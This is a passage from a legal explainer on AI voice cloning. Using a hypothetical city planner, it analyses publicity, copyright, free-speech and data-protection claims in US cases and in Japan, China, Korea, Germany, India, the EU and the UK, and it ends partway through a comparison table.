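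The actors' false advertising claim under the Lanham Act also failed. Lovo openly marketed its voices as clones, so it did not mislead customers about what they were buying. Its promise of "all commercial rights" may have been false, but Oetken held that the promise concerned the licence, not the nature or quality of the product.

### Contract and consumer protection

The same promise supported a claim under New York's consumer protection law, which has no such limit. Subscribers who used the clones could themselves be liable for using the actors' voices without written consent, so they received less than Lovo had promised. Oetken let Lehrman and Sage sue as competitors who had lost customers as a result.

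Their contract claims survived as well. Lovo's representatives had promised in Fiverr messages to use the recordings only for limited purposes. Oetken held that the messages could bind the company even though its representatives had used screen names. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP, rejecting TM and (most)*, calls the case a reminder of the risks of contracting badly with non-employees.

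The planner has no contract with Company A. California's unfair competition law would also be a poor substitute for her publicity claim, because a private claimant must have lost money or property. She has never sold narration, so she would struggle to show that the company took her customers.

### Wording the complaint against Company A

The planner should begin her complaint with the voice that Company A sells. She could allege that, without her consent, the company offers and advertises a synthetic voice that people who know her recognise as hers. This allegation describes a use of her identity and would be true whichever recording the company used and however its software works.

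| Allegation | Law that mainly governs it | Her prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Company A sells a voice that people recognise as mine | Right of publicity | Best claim |
| Company A downloaded and copied the conference video | Copyright | The claim probably belongs to the organiser |
| Company A profited by training on my talks | Copyright probably pre-empts a state claim | Poor |
| Customers think I endorse the voice | Trademark | Poor while the voice has an invented name |

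She should mention the copying, because it is evidence of the imitation, but she does not need to ask for compensation for the download itself. It would also be sensible to add that her claim does not depend on whether Company A trained a model, used an embedding or hired a mimic.

If the company's sales page plays a clip from the planner's real talk beside the clone, she should plead the use of the clip separately. The organiser may have a copyright claim over the clip, as Sage did over hers. The planner can still object that the company is using her identity to advertise a product, as the surfers in *Downing* objected to the use of a licensed photograph. It would be harder for her to object to a website that only sells copies of the talk, because that claim would resemble the one in *Fleet*.

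She could ask the organiser to transfer the copyright in the conference video to her, along with the right to sue for past infringement. She could then sue over the copying, but she would have to register the copyright first and would probably face a fair use defence. Adding a copyright claim would also let Company A move the case to federal court. Even if she won, section 114(b) and Oetken's ruling suggest that she would not gain control over new speech in her voice.

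A false endorsement claim fits Company B better, because it sells advice under her real name. Property developers who know her work might think she wrote or approved the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot also recites long passages from her conference talk, she should treat them as a separate copyright matter and first establish who owns the text.

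## Test the claim against free speech

A claimant can prove that someone used her voice without consent and still lose, because the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits state restrictions on speech. This defence matters most when the source is a public speech. A planner's remarks to a council usually concern public affairs, and residents need to be free to report, quote or mock them, or use them in a film, without her permission.

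Defamation law makes it hard for officials to punish criticism of their work, since they must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A broad right of publicity would let them avoid that requirement. The planner could sue over a mocking video because it used her voice, without proving that anything in it was false.

In *Zacchini*, the Supreme Court decided only that a television station had no constitutional right to broadcast a performer's entire act. The Court has not explained how to judge other uses, so lower courts have developed several tests, which can lead to different results on the same facts.

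### Newsworthiness

The oldest approach protects uses connected with news or other matters of public interest. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade, and the state's courts read that wording to exclude newsworthy and public-interest uses, so they may not need to decide the constitutional question.

The leading case is *Messenger v. Gruner + Jahr* (2000). A teenage magazine illustrated an advice column with photographs of a 14-year-old model. The column answered a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three people, and the model complained that readers would think she had written the letter. New York's highest court ruled for the magazine. It held that the false impression did not matter under the statute, because the column dealt with a matter of public interest, the photographs had a real relationship to it, and the column was not an advertisement in disguise.

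The same court had earlier upheld a judgment for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn against the publisher of a children's biography full of made-up dialogue and events, in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.* (1967). The judges in *Messenger* kept that precedent but limited it to works so fictional that they merely trade on someone's identity. A news programme that used the planner's clone to read out her published report could rely on *Messenger*. An invented interview with the clone, presented as a true account, would look more like the Spahn biography.

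### Transformative use

California's main test comes from its Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Gary Saderup, an artist, drew the Three Stooges, a comedy trio whose members had died, in charcoal. He sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts without permission from the company that owned the trio's rights. The lower courts thought that mass-produced copies of a drawing had no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that a printed book has as much protection as its manuscript. It also accepted that the drawing was expression rather than advertising.

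Saderup still lost. The court borrowed part of copyright's fair use defence and asked whether he had transformed the likeness into something of his own. The First Amendment protects an original work that uses a celebrity's likeness as one of its "raw materials", but the right of publicity prevails if the imitation is "the very sum and substance" of the work. Artistic skill doesn't matter, so a crude lampoon can be protected even if a superb portrait isn't. The justices saw Saderup's drawing as only a skilful, conventional portrait.

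The court gave an economic reason for the distinction. A fan who wants an ordinary picture of the Stooges will seldom accept a caricature instead, so parody does little damage to the market the right protects. The court called the right "essentially an economic right", and it does not let celebrities suppress portrayals they dislike.

Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the California Supreme Court applied the test to a comic book. Its villains, the Autumn brothers, were half human and half worm, with long white hair like that of the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. The publisher won because the musicians' likenesses were only raw material for the characters.

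Under *Comedy III*, courts in close cases also ask whether the work's value comes primarily from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, there is generally no claim. This test suits the planner's case badly, because nobody buys Company A's narration voice for her fame. Read literally, the rule would defeat the claims of nearly everyone who isn't famous, although section 3344 protects them too. A court could avoid that result by looking at the reason for the rule. The justices presumed that a work was transformative when its value came from the artist's creativity, skill and reputation, whereas Company A's product appeals to buyers because of how the planner sounds.

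### The quarterbacks in the video game

Ryan Hart, a quarterback for Rutgers University, wore number 13, stood six feet two inches tall and weighed 197 pounds. The Rutgers quarterback in a football video game published by Electronic Arts (EA) had the same number, height and weight. People playing the game could change the character's appearance but not his home town or team. EA had licensed the universities' names and stadium songs, but not the athletes' identities. For the purposes of its defence, EA admitted violating Hart's right of publicity and relied entirely on free speech.

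Jackson Walker's *Third Circuit Reverses Summary Judgment in Favor of Video Game Maker* notes that two federal trial judges had disagreed about Electronic Arts' college football game. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013), the Third Circuit accepted that video games are protected speech. All three judges chose the transformative use test, according to *It's in the Game* (2013), but they split two to one on the result. The majority ruled for Hart, a former college quarterback, because the game showed his digital counterpart playing college football, as he had, in a copy of a college stadium. Judge Thomas Ambro, dissenting, would have considered the whole game, including its original graphics, sounds and thousands of other characters.

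Later that year another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, reached the same result by the same margin in a suit led by Sam Keller, a former quarterback at Arizona State and Nebraska.

The disagreement affects customers who buy a cloned voice. Suppose one of Company A's customers uses the planner's voice to narrate a new novel. A judge who considers the whole audiobook would find that most of it is the novelist's own expression. A judge who considers only the planner's voice would find that the customer has not altered it and is using it for ordinary speech. The second approach, which the majority took in *Hart*, favours the planner, though a novel is much less about her than the game in that case was about football players.

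### Predominant purpose

Missouri's highest court chose a different test in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). Tony Twist was a professional ice hockey player known for fighting. Todd McFarlane, a comic book creator and hockey fan, gave Twist's name to a Mafia boss in his series *Spawn*. The villain did not look like Twist or play hockey, but McFarlane had acknowledged that the name came from Twist, and his company had marketed *Spawn* products to hockey fans.

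Under the transformative use test, McFarlane might well have won, because he had turned a hockey player into a gangster. The Missouri judges asked instead whether the product's predominant purpose was to exploit the commercial value of Twist's identity or to make an expressive comment about him. They found that McFarlane had used the name mainly to sell comics and related products. They set aside a ruling in McFarlane's favour and sent the case back for a new trial, which Twist won.

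This test is useful against a defendant who adds a little commentary to a product that sells because of someone's name. But many artists want both to say something and to make money, and judges have no reliable way to decide which purpose predominates. The *Hart* court rejected the test as too subjective.

### Films about real people

Courts have been much more protective of films and television dramas. Army sergeant Jeffrey Sarver, a bomb disposal expert, said the main character in *The Hurt Locker* was based on him. The screenwriter had spent time with Sarver's unit in Iraq as a journalist. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected his publicity claim. The court held that applying California law to the film would restrict speech because of its content, which requires a compelling justification, and found none. It distinguished Sarver from Zacchini and Keller, who had worked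 to build something they could sell.

That reasoning could weaken the planner's claim. Section 3344 protects her even though she has never sold her voice. But if she sues over a film about the harbour's rezoning, a court following *Sarver* could find that the state has little interest in protecting a market she has never entered.

Olivia de Havilland, an Oscar-winning actress, sued at 100 over *Feud*, a television drama about Bette Davis and Joan Crawford in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland. The trial judge let the case proceed, reasoning that the producers had tried to make the portrayal realistic and so had not transformed her. A California appeals court reversed in *de Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). It said the trial judge's reasoning would expose film-makers to a publicity claim if they portrayed someone accurately and a false light claim if they didn't. The court also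 found the drama transformative because de Havilland's character was a small part of it.

### The problem with an accurate clone

A voice clone makes this dilemma worse. Zeta-Jones interpreted de Havilland, and viewers knew they were watching an actress. A clone's developer tries to remove every difference from the original voice. The closer the developer gets, the more the voice itself resembles Saderup's literal drawing under the transformative use test.

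Yet an accurate imitation can serve a legitimate purpose. In the documentary *Roadrunner* (2021), Morgan Neville used software to make the voice of the dead chef and writer Anthony Bourdain read a few lines that Bourdain had written but never recorded, including part of an email. A distorted voice would have hurt the film, and the synthetic lines were a very small part of it. But audiences did not know which lines were synthetic until Neville revealed it in interviews, and many objected.

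Satire can need realism too. Hearing a familiar, serious voice read an absurd proposal is often the joke.

The best way to apply *Comedy III* is probably to separate the voice from what the defendant does with it. The court asked for expression of "something other than the likeness", and new words can supply that even when the sound is exact, though not always. If the planner's cloned voice reads a weather forecast, the words are new but make no use of her identity, unlike the words of a mock speech about her zoning plan.

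Judges have to examine how the imitation contributes to the particular work. They can't treat every new sentence as a transformation, because all voice clones speak new sentences and little of the publicity right would be left. But treating every accurate voice as a literal copy would threaten serious documentaries.

### The George Carlin special

In January 2024, the podcast company Dudesy released *George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up comedy in an imitation of the voice of the comedian, who died in 2008. His estate sued in federal court in California, bringing copyright and publicity claims. *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) describes the main allegations. The estate said that Dudesy had copied five decades of Carlin's routines to train an AI program, generated a script and a voice to perform it, promoted the special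 with AI-made pictures of him, and used it to sell merchandise and subscriptions.

Dudesy had some good arguments. The special opened with a statement that the voice was an imitation, and its jokes were about events after Carlin's death. California's statute on dead people's publicity rights also exempted audiovisual works and works of political value. But that exemption did not obviously cover the merchandise.

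The transformative use test would have been difficult to apply. In *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), a federal judge in New Jersey thought that Elvis Presley's estate would probably win its claim over *The Big El Show*, an impersonator's act. The judge reasoned that a skilful copy adds little creativity. Carlin's estate could have made the same argument about a special that copied his voice and his kind of comedy and might satisfy fans who wanted another Carlin show. Dudesy could have answered that new jokes about current events are creative work, even when delivered in an imitation of Carlin's voice.

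No court answered these questions. *Courts and Legislators Address the Right of Publicity in the Age* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) reports that the parties had settled by April 2024. The podcast's hosts agreed to remove the special and not to use Carlin's voice or image again without the estate's approval. A spokeswoman for one host had said that the other host, rather than AI, wrote the script. The settlement left open how much of the show AI had made and whether new material in a dead comedian's voice is transformative.

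California has since narrowed the exemption for audiovisual works through AB 1836, which still has exceptions for uses such as satire, parody and criticism. A future defendant in Dudesy's position would have to fit within one of those exceptions, and might not qualify for the satire exception just by imitating a satirist.

### California's election-deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a campaign advertisement, using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal and in September signed two bills on deceptive election content. Kohls sued at once, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platform X also challenged the laws. The court combined their cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*.

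One law, AB 2839, banned knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive, digitally altered material about candidates, officials and voting around election time. Any recipient could sue, even someone the material did not depict. Satire was lawful only with a label, in lettering so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He held that it regulated speech by its content and that the state had less restrictive ways to address deception, such as countering false videos with true information.

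The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive election material. Mendez also struck down this law, but he did so because it conflicted with Section 230's protection for platforms, without deciding the free speech question.

The AB 2839 ruling helps anyone who uses a cloned voice to comment on politics, because it shows that realism does not remove constitutional protection and that forcing a satirist to display a label can violate the First Amendment. If a politician tried to stop a similar parody with a publicity claim, Kohls could make many of the same arguments.

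But Mendez did not strike down the right of publicity. AB 2839 applied to political speech and let strangers sue over harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A publicity claim belongs to the person imitated and usually concerns commercial use. In his 2024 order, he mentioned privacy torts and defamation among the existing remedies for people harmed by altered videos. A company that sells the planner's voice for narration would find little support in his reasoning.

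### The fight over the NO FAKES Act

The same disagreement has slowed the proposed federal right over digital replicas. The bill's supporters emphasise its exclusions for news, parody and similar uses. Senator Marsha Blackburn listed several of them when the Judiciary Committee debated the bill in June 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons called the bill a "real compromise" reached after long discussions with the groups affected.

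Three Republicans on the committee supported sending the bill to the full Senate but wanted more protection for speech first. Mike Lee warned that Congress might "inadvertently chill free speech". Ted Cruz called legislating in this area "complicated and fraught with peril", and Eric Schmitt shared their concerns. Raw Story reports that when Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor in September, his examples included satire from The Onion and the AI-generated images that President Trump posts. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at scams that would be illegal offline.

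Civil-liberties groups worry more about what platforms would remove before a case reached court than about what courts would decide. In June 2026 the digital-rights group EFF joined the American Civil Liberties Union, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and others in a letter opposing the bill. They feared a "heckler's veto", in which someone who dislikes a lawful video gets it removed just by complaining.

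The penalties explain the fear. In the U.S. Senate text, a platform that has not made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules owes $5,000 for each display or copy of an unauthorised replica, up to $750,000 per work. It would reach the maximum after 150 displays:

$750,000 ÷ $5,000 = 150

EFF overstates the risk when it writes that any platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to that amount. A platform that has made a good-faith effort faces $25,000 per work, or the claimant's actual losses plus the platform's profits if those are higher. But EFF is right that the bill leaves a gap. It limits a platform to paying actual damages if the platform reasonably believed that a video was not a digital replica, but offers no similar protection if the platform knew the video was a replica and reasonably, but wrongly, thought it was parody, so removing the video is the safer choice.

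The sponsors added a way for users to contest removals in response to earlier criticism, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes as new in the 2026 version. A complainant must also consider the exclusions in good faith before sending a notice. Anyone who fails to do so owes at least $25,000, which should discourage careless complaints.

These changes help a film studio more than an anonymous satirist because a platform restoring a video must send the complainant the counter-notice, which includes the user's name and contact details. The 14-day wait would also keep a video about next Tuesday's council vote offline until after the vote. Roll Call quotes the technology trade group NetChoice calling the procedure "unworkable".

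Supporters and opponents of the NO FAKES Act both invoke free speech. Mitch Glazier, who heads the record industry's trade association, counts "free speech advocates" among the bill's supporters, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. In a letter on the 2025 version, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and its allies predicted that the bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review". The bill's exclusions make a successful constitutional challenge less likely in an ordinary parody case. The removal system is more vulnerable because it would pressure platforms to remove speech before a judge had found it unlawful.

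### The satirist's mock speech

Suppose the planner has recommended replacing a library with a car park. The satirist posts a video in which the planner's cloned voice proposes paving the river as well. The satirist doesn't charge for the video or use it to advertise anything.

| Test | Posted as satire | Used to sell flats |
|---|---|---|
| Newsworthiness | Protected: it concerns a public decision she took part in | Not protected: its purpose is advertising |
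| Transformative use | Probably protected: her voice is raw material for a joke about her plan | Probably not protected: the joke serves a sales message |
| Predominant purpose | Protected: the main purpose is comment | Not protected: the main purpose is selling |

The planner's best argument is that the video fails the transformative use test. It clones her voice exactly and has her address a council, as she does in life, just as the digital Hart played football. Humor does not always make an imitation transformative. In *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards* (2009), the Ninth Circuit let Paris Hilton sue over a greeting card that put her head on a cartoon waitress and used her catchphrase. The judges found the scene too similar to an episode of her television show to call it transformative without a trial.

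The satirist has a stronger free speech defence than Hallmark did. The mock speech criticises her recommendation by exaggerating it, and nobody would watch it as a substitute for her real presentation. *Comedy III* expressly protects lampooning, even when it is heavy-handed.

The free speech defense is weaker if viewers cannot tell that the video is a joke. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a vulgar parody of a well-known preacher, which the jury had found nobody could reasonably take as fact. If the satirist's video shows the planner announcing a plausible change to the parking rules, residents may believe it. She would then have a stronger claim for defamation or false light, depending on what the announcement made people think of her, and the satirist would struggle to defend the video as parody. A title such as "What she'd say if she were honest" would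 help the satirist without spoiling the joke.

### The same video as an advertisement

If a property developer bought the video from the satirist and added its logo and the words "Riverside flats from $400,000", the planner would have a strong claim against the developer, even though the mock speech itself was unchanged.

Courts give less protection to commercial speech, which mainly proposes a sale, and none to commercial speech that misleads. Samsung defended its robot version of Vanna White as a parody, but the Ninth Circuit answered that the joke was secondary to the message to buy Samsung's video recorders. The developer's joke is also secondary to a sales message.

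An advertisement can be commercial speech even if it doesn't mention a price. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a supermarket's full-page magazine tribute to the basketball player Michael Jordan. The page offered nothing for sale, but it featured the supermarket's logo and slogan, and the court treated it as commercial speech because it promoted the brand. The developer therefore could not avoid that classification just by removing the price.

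The satirist may still use a clip to advertise the satire itself. Courts generally allow advertisements for a protected work to show what is in it, and the NO FAKES Act has a similar exclusion. But if the satirist sold the video to the developer knowing how it would be used, the planner could argue that the satirist helped the developer exploit her identity. The original post would remain protected even if she won that claim.

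## Check the answer in other countries

Company A could have its office in Berlin and its customers in Tokyo, so the planner may need to know how foreign courts would treat her claim. Most countries have no separate right of publicity statute. Their courts often protect a voice, like a face, as part of someone's personality, or they apply unfair competition law. European data protection law can also cover copying recordings and training on them, even if no one ever hears the result. Under any of these laws, the fact that a recording was public rarely settles the matter.

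### Kenjiro Tsuda's suit against TikTok

Kenjiro Tsuda is a Japanese voice actor with a deep baritone, known abroad for voicing Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Between July 2024 and September 2025, an anonymous TikTok account posted 188 videos about urban legends and the occult, narrated in a voice that sounded like his. Tech Times UK's *Jujutsu Kaisen Star's Voice Allegedly Cloned for 188 TikTok Videos* (2026) reports that the account had more than 210,000 followers and averaged about 1.47 million views per video, or about 276 million in all. Tsuda's lawyers estimated that it earned ¥500,000 to ¥750,000 a month.

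Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that the account was called "Nanami" and that viewers often remarked on the resemblance. Its profile picture reportedly resembled a character Tsuda had played.

In November 2025 Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to make TikTok delete the videos, citing his publicity right and Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act. TikTok answered that the narrator had a "generic male voice". *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) reports that TikTok also said the uploader had explained on another website that the AI was trained on a friend's voice. Google's answer to David Greene is similar. None of TikTok's reported defences relied on the fact that anyone can hear Tsuda's voice in anime.

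The court ruled on September 30, 2026. Presiding Judge Aya Takahashi described a voice as a symbol of someone's personality, like a portrait, and said that using it without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights. Yamaguchi calls this the first acknowledgement in Japan of a right to one's voice. But the court dismissed Tsuda's request because the account had already closed, so there was nothing to delete.

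The court therefore did not need Takahashi's general remarks about voices to reach its result. Tech Times UK and *津田健次郎さんが「生成AIによる声を模倣した動画」の削除をTikTok側に求めた訴訟* (バスタ木工, 2026) both report that the court did not decide whether these videos infringed Tsuda's right, although one passage that Yamaguchi quotes could be read as a finding that the account did. The ruling also does not establish whether the voice came from Tsuda or from the uploader's friend. Other Japanese courts may follow Takahashi's remarks but do not have to. Tsuda's lawyer, Takashi Hirano, said the ruling had made both sides "look victorious".

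### Japan's publicity right

Japan's right of publicity was created by judges rather than the legislature. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of Japan's *2009 (Ju) 2056, Minshu Vol.66, No.2* (2012), known as the Pink Lady case. A women's magazine had illustrated an article about dieting through dance with old photographs of Pink Lady, a pop duo famous for its dance routines. Under the court's test, an unauthorised use is unlawful if its sole purpose is to exploit the person's power to attract customers. The court's examples were selling a likeness as a product, putting it on goods to make them stand out, and using it in advertising. The duo lost because the photographs supplemented the article.

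In August 2026, an expert panel applied this test to generative AI in a report for Japan's Ministry of Justice (法務省). The ministry summarised the report in *肖像、声等の無断利用による民事責任の在り方に関する検討会取りまとめ報告書* (2026). The report is not binding, but the ministry wants lawyers, rights holders and businesses to use it as guidelines, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel OKs Protection of Right of Voice*.

The panel accepted that the right covers voices and listed narration and audiobooks among the typical products. The claimant's voice must be able to attract customers, but one field or region is enough. The panel added that commercial use of a voice will often show that it can attract customers. Judge Noonan drew a similar inference from the call to Bette Midler's manager.

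That would help the planner, but the panel also requires customers to be able to tell whose voice it is, and Company A's customers have never heard of her. Recognition by her colleagues, which might be enough in New York, might not be enough in Japan.

The panel treated human impressionists differently from how the court did in *Midler*. It reasoned that an impressionist normally uses his own voice and attracts attention by his skill, so he infringes no right unless customers mistake him for the person he imitates. A company in Ford's position could therefore have a better defence in Japan, unless listeners thought they were hearing Midler.

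#### Tools, training and unpaid posts

The panel also considered who is responsible for an imitation. A general AI model is not anyone's voice, so supplying it does not ordinarily infringe the right. But a company probably infringes the right if it charges for a service and advertises how easily customers can generate a particular celebrity's voice. Selling a dataset devoted to one actor's voice can also be unlawful, though selling a large mixed dataset generally is not.

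The panel could not agree on whether training a model to reproduce a particular actor's voice could infringe the right. Some members thought it could, because the developer's overall aim was to exploit the actor's appeal. Others thought that training was too different from the Supreme Court's three examples. The panel accepted that an actor might get an order against such training if the order was necessary to prevent a later infringement.

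Someone who posts a clone without seeking income has not made a product. The panel thought a court could still find infringement if the person wanted followers or views, got many, and caused the performer a real business loss. The audience for a parody may come mainly for the new joke, and the use then falls outside the first of the Supreme Court's examples.

#### Protection for people who are not famous

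Japanese law also recognises a personal right not to have one's likeness used without good reason. In January 2026 the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2026) thought this right was unlikely to cover voices, but the panel concluded that it does. Courts decide whether the intrusion goes beyond what people must tolerate in ordinary life by weighing factors such as the person's position in society and the purpose and manner of the use.

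The planner could rely on this right without showing that her voice attracts customers. The panel mentioned a person's interest in keeping her likeness out of other people's control, and said that lacking a profit motive does not excuse the user. But the planner would normally recover compensation only for distress.

#### Labels and unfair competition

A 2025 note from Japan's economy ministry (METI), *肖像と声のパブリシティ価値に係る現行の不正競争防止法における考え方の整理について*, explains when the Unfair Competition Prevention Act might apply to the use of someone's voice. The voice has to be widely known as the sign of a business. In one example of a possible claim, someone posts a song performed by an AI version of a singer who never recorded it. In another, a company sells an alarm clock that speaks in a cloned voice. The claim is stronger if the clock also uses the person's characteristic phrases.

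A label can help a defendant under one law and hurt them under another. A title such as "I had AI [name] sing this", an example METI considers, would make it hard to claim that listeners were confused. A claim that does not depend on confusion is possible in theory, but only for a famous voice. Under the publicity right, however, the Justice Ministry's panel treated the same kind of title as evidence that the uploader was using that singer's voice.

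Performers' groups want clearer legislation. 杉本 (2026) reports in *生成AIによる「声・肖像」の無断利用、現行法の限界について議論* that the groups presented estimates of their losses to an economy ministry subcommittee in September 2026. The Tokyo Ticker cites an October report by the broadcaster NHK that the ministry was considering adding the word "voice" to the Act.

### Permission to record and permission to clone

In China and South Korea, courts have considered companies that obtained recordings lawfully and then went further than the speaker or singer had agreed.

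The Beijing Internet Court decided a case in April 2024 brought by a narrator whom reports name only by her surname, Yin. She had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave them to a software company, which turned her voice into a text-to-speech product. Other businesses distributed the product, and Yin discovered that an app was selling it.

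Article 1023 of China's Civil Code applies the rules on portraits to voices. The court held that a synthetic voice is protected if the public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and manner of pronunciation. It protected Yin's voice even though she was not a celebrity. The court also held that owning the copyright in her recordings did not entitle the media company to license an AI version of her voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan, and the software company and the app's operator to apologise. The businesses further down the chain did not have to pay because they were not at fault.

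Yin's case is the closest foreign case to the planner's claim against Company A. She could use its reference to "the relevant field" to rely on recognition by other planners. If Company A had bought the conference organiser's copyright, the case would also help her argue that the purchase did not include her voice.

The Korean case came from a singer of theme songs for cartoons and advertisements, who had supplied recordings to a company for AI training. The company then sold voice-synthesis data made from them. *목소리에도 주인이 있다* (정, 2026) explains that the contract covered training but did not specify that the result could sound almost identical to the singer or that the company could sell it. In July 2025 the Seoul Central District Court ordered the company to stop selling the data.

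The Seoul court applied a section of South Korea's unfair competition law, in force since June 2022, that protects people widely known in the country when a business uses their name, portrait, voice or signature contrary to fair commercial practice. The planner could not meet the fame requirement, but 정 notes that ordinary people can claim compensation for infringement of their personality rights.

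### A political video in Bruce Willis's German voice

German courts protect voices through the general right of personality, which they derived from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development. Germany has no statute devoted to voices.

In August 2025 the Berlin regional court (*Landgericht Berlin II*) applied that right to an AI clone. The actor who dubs Bruce Willis in German had sued a YouTuber for using a synthetic voice like the actor's in two political videos that also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Some viewers commented that they recognised the voice.

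The YouTuber argued that he had obtained the voice lawfully from a software provider and that the videos were satire. The court held that the provider's permission did not replace the actor's. It also found that the videos did not comment on the actor but used the voice to attract viewers and promote the shop. The actor recovered €4,000 under the law of unjust enrichment, based on a notional licence fee of €2,000 for each video.

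The California satirist would be in a better position, because the mock speech is about the planner's own proposal. If the satirist instead used a well-known actor's voice to mock the planner, the Berlin ruling would be a much closer precedent.

### Arijit Singh and the voice tools

The Bombay High Court's order in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024) covers toolmakers as well as people who publish imitations. Singh is one of India's best-known singers. The defendants included businesses that offered AI tools for turning any voice into his, sellers of merchandise with his picture, and people who registered his name as a web address.

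India has no publicity statute either. Justice Riyaz Chagla relied on personality rights developed by Indian judges and on performers' moral rights under copyright law. He wrote that making such tools available without a celebrity's permission violated the celebrity's rights. In his view, freedom of expression allows people to comment on a celebrity but not to exploit the celebrity's identity commercially.

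Chagla issued an interim order banning the defendants from exploiting Singh's name, voice, singing style, mannerisms and image. He awarded no damages, and the evidence had not yet been tested at trial. Most American courts would not go as far as protecting singing style. The order also depends on Singh's fame, so it offers the planner little direct help.

### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. That includes a video of a named speaker and a transcript of what she said, even if both are public. In *Satamedia* (2008), a Finnish business took people's income details from public tax records and sold them by text message. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law still applied, even though anyone could already obtain the information.

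Anyone who uses such a recording needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. Company A does not have the planner's consent, so it would probably claim a "legitimate interest". It would have to show that its interest was lawful, that it needed her recording to pursue it, and that her interests did not outweigh its own. The person's reasonable expectations count in that balance. A speaker at a council meeting expects residents to watch the video and reporters to quote it, but she does not expect a company to sell her voice. Company A could also have hired a willing narrator, which weakens its claim that it needed her recording.

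Article 9 adds stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Company A could argue that these rules don't apply because it uses the planner's speaker embedding to generate speech, not to identify her. Article 9 also exempts data that the person has "manifestly made public", but only from the stricter rules, so the company would still need a legal ground under Article 6.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate her voice contains personal data, although developers sometimes argue that a finished model contains none.

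Data protection law can therefore help where a publicity claim fails. Even if Company A had blended the planner's voice with others beyond recognition, it would still have needed a legal ground to copy her recording and compute an embedding from it. Company B would also need a legal ground to build a nameless planning assistant from her transcripts.

The planner could rely on the GDPR despite living in California if Company A operated from an office in the EU. If the company had no establishment there, the GDPR would generally protect only people who were in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier to rely on legitimate interests when developing AI, so a claimant would need to check the wording in force.

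#### Journalism and art

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism, scholarship, art and literature where these are necessary to protect free expression. The details vary by country.

The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly. In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The court held that the recording contained the officers' personal data, even though they were public officials at work. It also held that the man could qualify for the journalism exemption without being a professional reporter, if his only aim was to inform the public.

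The satirist could claim a similar exemption for artistic expression, and a documentary-maker one for journalism. Company A could hardly claim either exemption for a narration voice it is selling.

### Denmark's bill

On October 8, 2026, Denmark's government put a bill before parliament that would give people a specific right against realistic AI imitations of their face or voice, according to 정. The bill would amend the Copyright Act to require a person's consent before anyone publishes such an imitation of them. It would protect ordinary people as well as performers, and the publisher would have to prove consent. The government wants it to take effect in January 2027, but parliament must pass it first.

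The Danish bill's rule on proof would help the planner because Company A would have to prove that she gave permission, whereas in California she has to prove that she did not consent. A record of downloading a public video would not be enough. The draft that the Danish government released for comment in 2025 made exceptions for satire and parody, so the satirist would need to check whether the final text keeps them.

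### The United Kingdom

English law gives people no general right over their image or voice. A claimant usually has to rely on passing off, which stops a business from misrepresenting a connection with someone else's trade. She must prove that she has goodwill (a reputation that brings in customers), that the defendant's misrepresentation was likely to deceive the public, and that it damaged her goodwill.

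Passing off can cover photographs taken in public. In *Fenty v. Arcadia* (2015), the fashion chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photograph of the singer Rihanna taken while she was filming a music video in Northern Ireland. Topshop had a licence from the photographer, but Rihanna still won because many buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The Court of Appeal stressed that selling a garment with a celebrity's picture on it is not in itself passing off.

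The law on imitated voices is less certain. In *Sim v. H.J. Heinz* (1959), the actor Alastair Sim objected to a television advertisement for baked beans in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused a temporary ban and left open whether a voice could support a passing off claim.

The planner would probably lose such a claim against Company A, because customers can't identify her from the invented name. Company B could be liable if she sells planning advice in Britain and clients there think she is behind the chatbot. She may have a better claim against Company A under the UK's own version of the GDPR, which has exemptions for journalism and art.

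In a consultation on copyright and AI opened in December 2024, the British government also asked whether the law adequately protected people against digital replicas and whether the country should have a personality right. A consultation does not create a new legal claim, so a claimant would have to check whether Parliament had since passed a law.

### The planner's claim abroad

| Legal system | Legal basis | Fame needed? | Commercial use needed? | Treatment of public recordings |
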